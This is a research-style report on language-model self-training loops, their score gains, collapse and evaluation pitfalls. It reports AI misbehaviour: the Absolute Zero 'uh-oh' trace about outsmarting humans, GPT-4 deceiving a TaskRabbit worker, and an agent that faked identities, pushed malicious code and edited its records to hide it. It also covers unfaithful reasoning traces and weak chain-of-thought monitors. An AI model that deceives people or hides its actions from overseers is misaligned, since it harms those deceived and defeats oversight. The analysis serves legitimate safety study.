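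After three rounds, both models had lower average scores on six benchmarks. The 7B model fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how the text began, and the 13B model fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. The models also generally became worse at predicting their original pretraining text.

Filtering didn't help either. The researchers had the 7B model write three times as much text and kept only the third that it found most predictable, least predictable or in between. The best of these versions matched the original model's score of 59.9. The filter relied on the model's own probabilities, so it added no new information about which texts were worth keeping.

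To check that the training itself wasn't at fault, they also trained both models on a billion tokens of the data used in OLMo-2's second stage of pretraining. The 7B model's score rose to 60.6. The 13B model's stayed at 65.3, whereas one round on its own text had lowered it to 64.5. GPT-4o also picked the original pretraining text over the 7B model's unprompted writing in 86% of comparisons after one round and 98% after three.

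Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-training succeeds, the success is probably due to "human-designed, strategic synthetic pipelines" and not to the model refining itself. Their experiment shows that a capable model doesn't improve just by rereading its own text, which supports part of this conclusion. But it doesn't test any of the successful pipelines or identify which parts of them people had to design.

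The successful loops use information from outside the model. STaR uses known answers, SEAL uses passages, and Absolute Zero uses the results of running programs. In self-play pretraining, the learner trains on the machine's actual output rather than the generator's prediction of it. A short program can produce a long sequence that neither the generator nor the learner could have predicted. R-Zero has no outside check, but it differs from the OLMo-2 experiment because it selects questions and reinforces the majority answer.

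### Model collapse in pretraining

The OLMo-2 study also bears on an older warning about model collapse. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each generation of a model trains on text from the one before, the models gradually lose information about the original data, starting with whatever is rare. This involves only repeated copying, unlike the collapse of R-Zero, which involved a reward.

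Rare subjects can disappear from training data by chance alone. Suppose 1% of a model's texts mention a rare language, and the next model trains on 100 of those texts. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions the language, in which case the new model can't learn about it from them or pass anything on to the next one. Larger samples slow the loss, but anything rare enough can still disappear.

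One response was that the experiments had been too artificial. Nakamura and colleagues note that studies reporting collapse have mostly used very small models and let them write freely, while studies reporting improvement have used stronger models with careful prompts and filters. When they let capable models write freely, scores still fell, so small models can't be the whole explanation. But the scores fell only one or two points in three rounds, a milder decline than the word "collapse" suggests. The researchers acknowledge that models much larger than 13 billion weights might behave differently.

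Gerstgrasser and colleagues offered another response in 2024, arguing that collapse depends on discarding the human data. If developers keep the original data and add each generation's text to it, they argued, errors no longer grow without limit. Nakamura and colleagues trained on generated text alone in every round, so their results don't contradict this. When developers retain human data, people still supply part of what the model trains on.

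### Levels of supervision

The L0 to L4 scale in the survey by Yang and colleagues compares these systems more systematically, by what people have to keep supplying while a model trains.

| Level | What people keep supplying | Nearest examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | An answer or judgement for every training example | STaR, SEAL |
| L1 | Criteria that a reusable grader applies to many answers | Self-Rewarding, on the border with L2 |
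| L2 | Tasks and environments, but not most of the feedback | Training on majority votes over existing questions |
| L3 | Broad goals, limits and starting conditions | Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in part |
| L4 | Intentions, safety limits and independent checks | None of the five |

Many methods fit more than one level. Yang and colleagues list STaR among methods that generate their own training material because the model writes the reasoning. This report places it at L0 because its questions and answers are fixed. SEAL's rewards also depend on a human answer to every question.

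Absolute Zero and R-Zero are harder to classify. Both generate their own tasks, but Absolute Zero relies on Python and R-Zero on a fixed voting procedure, so neither creates the environment it learns in. The survey groups R-Zero with methods between L2 and L3 and Absolute Zero with those between L3 and L4, even though it marks both as supplying their own rewards and tasks but not their environment. The difference in level is therefore not very informative.

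A higher level isn't necessarily better, and Yang and colleagues say the scale doesn't measure ability or reliability. R-Few, from Yu and colleagues, adds human examples to R-Zero, which moves it down the scale but improved its scores.

The levels also leave out whatever people supplied before training began. They measure how much work people must keep doing, not how much human knowledge the system contains. By these definitions, self-play pretraining would sit close to Absolute Zero because both generate their own tasks on a machine that people provide, even though self-play pretraining started from random weights and Absolute Zero started from a model that had learned from human text.

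The survey also describes 2025 systems from two leading developers. DeepSeek-R1 learned from mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with predefined tests, which puts its feedback at L0. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, also used model-generated training data, but with explicit criteria for success and for how the model should use tools. Yang and colleagues discuss those criteria under L1.

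## Whether self-training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Apart from AlphaZero and self-play pretraining, all the loops described so far start from a model that has already learned from human text. When such a loop raises a score, it may have given the model a new ability or only made it more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. If loops only improve reliability, self-training can only bring a model closer to a limit set by pretraining, whereas a loop that adds abilities could in principle keep improving a model after developers run out of human text.

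A language model gives every possible text some probability, so no solution is impossible for it. Researchers therefore test whether it finds a correct solution within a fixed number of attempts. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary RLVR, which uses human-written problems but updates a model in much the same way as Absolute Zero and R-Zero do.

### One attempt or many

Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, on average. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ each time, its chance of at least one success is

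$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems.

Suppose a test has ten problems. Before training, a model solves six of them 40% of the time and the other four, which need an unusual approach, 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate on the six to 75%, but the model stops using the unusual approach and never solves the other four again.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
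|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 60% | 72% | 98% |
| After training | 45% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The trained model does much better on a single attempt, but the original solves nearly every problem when given 64 attempts. GRPO can produce this result because 66% of the time, all eight attempts at one of the four harder problems fail, and the model learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, successes on the six easier problems keep reinforcing its usual approach.

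Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models with 7 to 32 billion weights beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but fell behind when each had many. In one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. They found the same pattern in coding and in problems with images.

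With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right answer to a math question by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K questions it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test.

Training on reasoning traces from a much stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead of its base model as both were given more attempts at each problem, so the base model's size was not what limited it. A self-training loop, however, has no stronger model to learn from.

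Even if training only improves reliability, the practical effect can be large. A high pass@256 is of little use without a way to pick out the one correct attempt in 256. Gains in reliability also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time.

### Longer training

One reply to Yue and colleagues was that most training runs stop too early. In 2025, the chip company NVIDIA introduced Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), which trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for thousands of steps and included measures to keep the model's attempts varied. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* says ProRL showed that longer training could expand the range of problems a model can reason about.

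Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at NVIDIA, tested that claim question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave ProRL's second version and its starting model at least 1,024 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. Both models solved 2,388 questions, neither solved 793, only the ProRL model solved 48, and only the starting model solved 175. Some of these differences are luck, since a model with a one-in-5,000 chance of solving a question may solve it in one set of attempts and not in the next. But luck alone would tend to produce similar numbers of gains and losses.

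Two kinds of puzzle show how much the number of attempts matters:

| Puzzle | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On three other kinds of puzzle, an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts tested. Longer training therefore seems to have let the model solve some new problems, though it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

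ProRL's progress also stalled after about 3,000 steps. NVIDIA restarted it by raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. The model's coding score then rose from 52.0 to 56.6, compared with 52.7 when training continued with 16 attempts. The run with 512 attempts lasted almost three times as long, but it was already ahead after 98 hours. These benchmark scores don't count newly solvable problems, so they don't establish that the model could solve a wider range of problems.

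### Learning to combine skills

Research suggests that the result of self-training depends on what the starting model can already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given up to 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29, so training had mainly made it more reliable. Much longer training produced a modest further gain in reasoning.

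In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) studied problems that the starting model couldn't solve, built from two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Qu taught three small models each operation separately until they made almost no mistakes, then tested them on sequences of two to four operations that mixed both. None solved any test problem in 64 attempts.

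Reinforcement learning on such sequences left two of the three models at zero. The third, Gemma-3-1B, improved, and Qu found that it had occasionally succeeded on the training problems before reinforcement learning began, solving 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. In other versions, Qu first showed the models some worked examples of mixed sequences:

| Model | Worked examples | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@64, before and after |
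|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0%, 47.6% | 0%, 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4%, 45.2% | 18.0%, 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1%, 98.8% | 89.3%, 100% |

Reinforcement learning raised both measures when successes were rare, but mostly raised pass@1 when they were already common. Qu argues that this could reconcile earlier findings, because researchers had tested models in different starting conditions.

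Other experiments fit this account. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had already seen two-part examples. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or a longer version of it, but the model still learned to use that form. The base model could write such expressions but almost never used them on the right puzzles, so training seems to have taught it when to use them.

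Language models learn new combinations of familiar skills more easily than they learn new skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found only modest gains on tasks that required skills missing from training, such as moving from ordinary search trees to multi-dimensional ones.

On balance, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability, but can also teach a model to combine skills in new ways if it succeeds at least occasionally. The experiments behind this evidence used fairly small models, and the much larger training runs at leading laboratories may behave differently.

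Self-generated tasks may have an advantage over a fixed set. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new reasoning are the ones on which every attempt fails. A proposer can write easier versions that the solver sometimes gets right, as in Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving loop.

### Gains from random rewards

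Scores can also rise when the rewards contain no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same questions but with different rules for giving a reward of 1 or 0. The table gives the gains on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
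| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

With models from the Llama and OLMo families, random and deliberately wrong rewards produced little improvement or made the scores worse.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to the Python code that Qwen2.5-Math often writes while reasoning about maths problems, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were useless.

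Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain why random rewards can strengthen what a model already tends to do, instead of pushing it equally in all directions. Clipping is a part of GRPO that limits how much a batch of training can change a word's probability. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 2% can rise only to about 2.4%, but a word with a probability of 90% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 108%.

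Researchers still disagree about why random or wrong rewards raise Qwen's scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes one explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' own results give this some support. On a 2025 competition written after the models' training data was collected, random, wrong and other weak rewards changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

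The other explanation is that stronger models benefit from almost any reward, regardless of family. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of one version of OLMo-2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training prompts included an instruction to solve a maths problem, but had meaningless strings of tokens in place of questions. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect isn't unique to Qwen.

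A self-training result on a Qwen model needs a control in which the same model is trained the same way but with random rewards. Otherwise, a gain that seems to come from the model's own grades or pseudo-labels might have appeared without them. Tests on other model families and on questions newer than the model also help. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that a trained model should at least outperform the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no training.

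Absolute Zero's results only partly meet these standards. Its gains on Llama were much weaker, but its Qwen coder model gained far more in mathematics than the two models that started from the same coder and trained on curated coding problems. More training on code was evidently not enough to produce the larger gain, though this comparison does not replace a run with random rewards.

### How a model can learn from its own output

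A model can improve on its own output partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take many trial divisions, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication.

Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of problems correctly and, when judging its own answers, accepts 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 24 correct and 14 wrong, so 63% of the accepted answers are correct. Training on them can improve the model without any outside check. If the model accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, only 30% of the accepted answers would be correct, the same share as before selection.

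Training can use up the judge's advantage over the solver. As the solver stops making mistakes the judge can recognise, a larger share of its remaining errors are ones the judge accepts. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) mention this closing gap as one existing explanation for why self-training loops eventually get worse.

Running code contributes in another way. A model that can't reliably trace a Python program learns something from the result, even though running the program adds no information in the classical sense of information theory, because the program and its input already determine the output. AlphaZero is an extreme case. The rules of chess determine the best moves, but nobody could have worked those moves out just by reading the rules.

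Running code shows only what a program does, so a model must get facts about the world from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues make a related distinction between rewards based on a model's own confidence and rewards based on observable results, such as a test passing or a game ending.

### Measuring learnable information

Two papers from 2026 try to measure how much a model can still learn from the data its loop produces. The first, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, starts from the shortest way to describe the data $X$ using a model $P$ with limited size and computing time:

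$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second term is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the model. For the best model, $P^{*}$, the first term measures the learnable information, or epiplexity, and the second measures what still looks random to a learner with those limits.

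A thousand repetitions of the digit 8 contain almost no learnable information, because a tiny model can predict them perfectly. A thousand random digits also contain almost none, because no model can compress them below about 3,300 bits. Useful data lies in between, with patterns that take some work to learn and then make the rest easier to predict. A stronger model can also detect structure in a sequence that a weaker model can't distinguish from random data.

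The researchers estimate learnable information from how much a model's predictions improve during training. If 1,000 tokens take an average of 3 bits each to encode when the model first processes them and 2 bits each after training, the model has learned about 1,000 bits.

They applied this to Absolute Zero's three types of task. Induction tasks, where the solver writes a program, contained far more learnable information than the other two. This fits the drop in Absolute Zero's score when Zhao and colleagues left induction out. The amount of learnable information rose with solver size up to a point and then fell, possibly because the largest solvers memorised the data instead of learning its patterns.

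Over several rounds of the loop, the amount of learnable information fluctuated instead of growing, while the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks became repetitive. The paper attributes such plateaus to a proposer and verifier that may not keep up with the solver, a fixed model size and thinking time, and a lack of new information from outside. The experiments were small and didn't test whether fixing these problems would keep a loop improving. The paper also warns that learnable information isn't necessarily useful for the task.

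Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure, which compares each round's data with the previous round's. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from round $t-1$. Then they calculate its average prediction loss per token, $\bar{\ell}$, on the data from both rounds:

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

If the loss is 1.5 on the old data and 1.8 on the new data, the gain is 0.3. A gain near zero suggests that the new round resembles the old one. If the small model fitted the old data exactly, the gain would equal

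$$C_t = D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1})$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of the data in round $t$. The first term measures how far the two distributions differ, and the other two measure the change in entropy, or unpredictability.

They ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds. The gain reached zero in the third round, and accuracy peaked in the fourth:

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
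|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Pass@1 and pass@8 rose together and then fell together, unlike in the trade-off that Yue and colleagues found. Eight attempts are too few to tell whether the early rounds enabled the model to solve new problems. Wang and colleagues attribute the later decline to repeated training on answers the model was already likely to give, which narrows its range of solutions without teaching it anything new.

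The measure was a useful warning in all six monitored self-training runs, falling below a threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below the threshold raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a point of the accuracy at the best possible stopping time. The measure did not require problems with known answers, unlike the tests that revealed R-Zero's decline in the original experiments.

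This "learnable information gain" measures how unexpected the new text is, not how much a model can learn from it. A round of random digits would score highly, and a round of new but very regular problems could score zero if the fall in entropy cancelled out the difference between the distributions. Reworded old problems could also count as new, as they did under R-Zero's repetition penalty.

Wang and colleagues also used the measure to give more weight to unfamiliar examples during training. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 53.6 on seven maths benchmarks with this weighting and the stopping rule, and 50.2 without either. When the model had little left to learn from the loop, they added outside examples that resembled its past mistakes, and the average rose by another 2.1 points.

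## What the "uh-oh moment" shows

A self-training loop can also change a model in ways that test scores don't capture. The best-known possible example comes from Absolute Zero, in which Zhao and colleagues ran their method on Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta. At training step 132, the model wrote a reasoning trace that alarmed them. The trace starts with a command to design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" whose output is extremely hard to deduce from its input. The function should puzzle "your peers" and keep machine learning models "such as Snippi" guessing. The stated aim is to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and the trace ends with a dedication to "the brains behind the future".

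Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment". They describe the trace as unusual and potentially concerning, and conclude that the loop still needs human oversight, even though it needs fewer human-written tasks. They don't claim that the model had acquired its own goal.

Some readers were more worried. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called alapmi described the trace as urging the model to outsmart humans and machines, and asked whether existing safety methods would work on a model that expands its own range of tasks. When the same question was posted on LessWrong, another forum, the replies were about the method rather than the trace. One commenter thought giving an AI so much control over its training was very problematic. Another replied that the real problem was learning from a reward signal instead of human data, which would apply to all reinforcement learning.

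### The assignment behind the trace

The model was acting as the proposer when it wrote the trace, so it was supposed to be planning a hard puzzle. It was told to write a program and an input for a "test subject", who would have to work out the output as an I.Q. test. The instructions listed difficulty and creativity among the criteria for a good program, and required the model to plan how its program would be challenging before writing any code.

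Much of the trace has a counterpart in these instructions:

| In the trace | In the instructions |
|---|---|
| A function whose output is extremely hard to deduce | Code that takes "deep algorithmic reasoning to deduce the output from the input" |
| "ludicrous and convoluted" | Creativity, complex logic and long reasoning in many steps |
| "Snippi", perhaps an invented name | The word "snippet", which appears again and again |
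| Puzzled peers and outsmarted opponents | A test subject who takes an I.Q. test |
| "less intelligent humans" and "the brains behind the future" | Nothing similar |

The proposer's reward encouraged the same thing. It favours tasks the solver can barely do, and the solver is itself a machine learning model, so the proposer was more or less rewarded for outsmarting an intelligent machine.

### A boastful version of the instructions

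The simplest explanation is that the model restated its assignment in a style it had learned from human writing. Programmers hold contests for deliberately unreadable code, and puzzle advertisements promise to baffle the cleverest people. The trace opens with a command and refers to "your peers", so it reads more like a poster for a coding contest than a private plan. A base model could plausibly continue an assignment by restating it more emphatically, in which case "the aim" in the trace would be the aim of the exercise.

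Other proposals in the paper also restate the instructions, but in plainer language. One describes the task as requiring a new function challenging enough to need algorithmic reasoning. Another calls for "an intelligent problem" that takes many steps to solve. The Llama trace differs mainly in its tone and its comparison between machines and humans. The instructions don't account for that comparison, but similar remarks are common in science fiction and online discussions of AI.

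If this explanation is right, an untrained copy of Llama should write such traces about as often when given the same instructions. The traces should be much rarer if the instructions no longer mention test subjects, I.Q. tests or difficulty. Zhao and colleagues report neither comparison, so the wording is the only evidence for the explanation.

### A habit that the reward strengthened

Training may also have made this kind of language more common. The proposer's reward depends on its program, but the update changes the probability of the whole response, including the trace. Suppose proposals for one type of task earn an average reward of 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a boastful plan leads to a program that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75 and the score is (0.75 − 0.4) / 0.3, or about +1.2. The update then makes both the boast and the program more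 likely.

The habit would keep growing only if boastful plans led to better-rewarded programs than plain ones do. Otherwise, training would raise and lower the likelihood of boasting about equally, though a few lucky rewards could still make boasts more common for a while. A boast might increase the reward by steering the model towards more complicated code, but it could also reduce it, because a program so convoluted that the solver always fails gets no reward.

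Nothing in the training held the model to its original style. Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its original output probabilities, but Zhao and colleagues left it out. Boasts could also have spread without any change to the weights. The proposer's prompt includes six earlier programs, and the system keeps the comments in programs that the model writes during self-play. If one of those comments dared the reader to outsmart the machine, the model could write similar comments in later proposals.

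If this explanation is right, boastful traces should become more common during training, tend to come before programs with above-average rewards, and become rarer if the model is rewarded for easier tasks. The paper doesn't report how often such traces occurred at any stage of training, and it doesn't include the program that followed the trace or that program's reward. Zhao and colleagues also trained five Qwen models with the same reward but mention such traces only from Llama. Unless they read the Qwen traces less closely, the reward alone probably wasn't enough to produce the boasting, and something in Llama's pretraining contributed too.

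### An aim outside the puzzles

The most worrying possibility is that training gave the model a general tendency to work against people, which would also affect its behaviour in other situations. Betley and colleagues' results with insecure code give some reason to take this seriously. But they measured how often the disturbing behaviour happened and compared the rate with the original model's.

A LessWrong commenter suggested how a loop like Absolute Zero's might produce something similar. The proposer could learn to set problems that the solver does badly on because of ethical reluctance, such as problems involving hacking. Training would then reward the solver for overcoming that reluctance, and the effect might carry over to other kinds of bad behaviour. This seems more likely in a model already trained to refuse harmful requests than in a base model such as this one, because the solver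 must have some reluctance to overcome. The task in the "uh-oh" trace is also difficult rather than harmful.

A general aim of this kind should also be visible when the model isn't setting puzzles. For example, the model might mislead people who ask for advice, or sabotage code it is supposed to repair. Zhao and colleagues report only coding and mathematics scores for the Llama model, which can't reveal such behaviour. The trace is the only evidence for a wider aim, and the instructions explain most of it.

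The model was also weak. It solved 10.6% of the problems in MATH-500 before training and 13.2% after. It probably could not have carried out an elaborate plan, though a weak model can still learn bad behavior.

### Whether the words affected the program

The trace might not have influenced the program. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes how a model can get from the prompt to the answer without relying on its trace, so that even a plausible trace is misleading. Llama's prompt already asked for a hard program, and the model might have written the same one after a modest plan.

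Much of the research on this problem is about traces that leave something out. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the traces mentioned the hints in only 20% to 30% of cases, according to Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) also notes that models can omit the true causes of their decisions. A trace without threatening language therefore does not prove that a model is safe. The "uh-oh" trace raises the opposite problem, because words that sound like a motive may have no effect on what the model does.

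In another trace from the same Llama model, the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning, although Zhao and colleagues present the trace as an example of the model keeping track of a program's variables. The task was to predict the output of a program that checks if the word "cookie" starts with "code". The model invents a value, "codecandide", for one of the variables and decides that the check succeeds "for a minute", which would make the output True. It then gives the correct answer, False.

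These problems are common. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that traces often contain unsound steps, have no influence on the answer or leave out something relevant. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that how closely a trace matches the model's actual reasoning depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. Results from other models therefore can't establish what happened in this one.

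In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that people often confuse three claims: that a trace is visible, that it reflects the computation behind the answer, and that a monitor can use it to detect a particular behaviour. Each claim needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues established only that the "uh-oh" trace exists.

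Li, Ma and colleagues tested whether a model's stated reasoning affected its answers. While the model analysed code for security flaws, they suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a flaw. This changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns, which is modest evidence that the reasoning affected its verdicts.

Monitoring these traces was harder. A jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, yet its grades for one model matched the human grades only 42% of the time. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury graded only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, it unanimously accepted a false claim that a hidden character would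 cause a memory error, although the functions all stop at that character.

In a second experiment, a monitor identified cases in which a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule that looked only at the final answers did just as well, so the experiment didn't show that the traces were useful. To pass a similar test, a monitor for something like the "uh-oh" trace would have to predict some harmful behaviour better than a check of the behaviour itself.

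### One trace among thousands

Rare traces are also hard to interpret without knowing how many other traces there were. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, criticise research on "scheming" (the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) for relying too much on anecdotes. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but researchers hadn't worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs.

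Summerfield and colleagues list casual reading of reasoning traces among the weak sources of evidence. One example is the story that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived the worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out computer programs. People often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues don't discuss Absolute Zero, but anyone who cites its trace as proof of a hostile aim similarly leaves out that the instructions asked for a puzzle to defeat a test subject.

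Zhao and colleagues mention "several instances" of worrying traces from Llama, but they print one and give no total. The model wrote 64 proposals for each of three task types at every step, or about 25,000 by step 132. If an untrained model wrote something this lurid only once in 5,000 proposals, the chance of at least one in 25,000 would still be more than 99%.

The effect of such a discovery on the odds that training gave the model a hostile aim is

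$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{at least one such trace} \mid \text{aim})}{P(\text{at least one such trace} \mid \text{no aim})}$$

The top of the fraction can't exceed 1 and the bottom is above 0.99, so finding a single trace would raise the odds by less than 1%. An untrained model would produce about five traces, so finding 500 would be strong evidence that training had changed something, though not necessarily that it had created an aim. The untrained model's true rate is unknown. If it were one in a million, even one trace would be surprising.

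One reply to this criticism is that rare traces can be early warnings. A single example disproves the claim that a model never does something, and waiting for a complete study could be dangerous if the behaviour might become catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes help highlight possible risks, and that an alarming trace is suggestive. But they object to lowering the standard of evidence because the stakes are high. They give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. One call isn't enough to tell whether the player is cheating or made an honest mistake.

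The early-warning argument is a good reason to follow up the "uh-oh" trace, since counting similar traces would take little effort compared with the harm of ignoring a real problem, but it doesn't justify concluding that self-training makes models hostile. Zhao and colleagues' call for oversight is easier to defend because, whatever caused the trace, the model was writing thousands of its own training tasks and its output surprised the people who had designed the loop.

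Actions are stronger evidence than words in a trace. In 2026, Scientific American described an incident at the same UK institute involving an agent that ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The agent created fake online identities and tried to pressure a maintainer of a real open-source project into approving malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute detected the incident through unusual network traffic. The incident isn't evidence about self-training loops, but the model's deception was observed directly rather than inferred from a trace.

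### An experiment to separate the explanations

Zhao and colleagues released their code, models and logs, so other researchers could test the explanations. The explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Restated instructions | Rewarded habit | General aim from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same instructions, before and after training | Similar rates | More boasts after training | More boasts after training |
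| Neutral instructions, after training | Few boasts | Fewer boasts, but perhaps still some | Hostile language may continue |
| Training with a reward for easier tasks | Little change | Fewer boasts | Depends on what caused the aim |
| Tasks other than setting puzzles | No change | Little change | More harmful behaviour |

The researchers would need to define what counts as an alarming trace before reading any results. Trained and untrained copies of Llama would write proposals from identical prompts, including the same six earlier programs, so that leftover comments couldn't cause a difference. People would grade the traces without knowing which copy had written them. A language model could search the traces first, but Li, Ma and colleagues' results are a reason to check its work, including some traces it didn't flag.

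The samples would have to be large. If "several instances" meant five in a full run of 500 steps, the rate would be about one in 20,000 proposals. A sample would then need about 60,000 proposals to have a 95% chance of including even one instance. Suppose each copy wrote 100,000 proposals, and the graders found ten alarming traces from the trained copy and two from the untrained one. If the true rates were equal, the trained copy would produce at least ten of the twelve only about 2% of the time.

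In the neutral instructions, the researchers could ask for a function with a certain number of steps and leave out the test subject and the I.Q. test. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a similar change for research on scheming. A model that wavers between completing a task and obeying an order to shut down looks menacing, but the same conflict could be about which of two desserts to recommend. If the model behaved the same way in both cases, its behaviour would look menacing only because of the story.

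The researchers could also replace the boast in a trace with a plain plan, let the model finish the proposal from there, and compare how often the solver succeeds with and without the boast. If the programs were just as hard, the boast probably had little effect on them.

Testing other rewards would require new training runs. Chae and colleagues showed that this is feasible by training with an altered reward, but they used only Qwen coder models and weren't looking for alarming traces. An experiment with Llama should include one version that rewards easy tasks and another that trains only the solver. It should also repeat each version with several random seeds, because a habit could become common in one run by chance.

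The tests outside puzzle-setting matter most for safety. Both copies of Llama should answer requests for advice, repair code and do tasks that give them a chance to deceive someone. The instructions shouldn't hint that deception is expected. A base model can produce hostile or misleading text without going through the loop, so the researchers would need to compare how often each copy does so. Equal rates would point to pretraining as the source, while a higher rate in the trained copy would be the first evidence that the model had learned more from the loop than how to set puzzles.

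## Measured changes in safety after self-training

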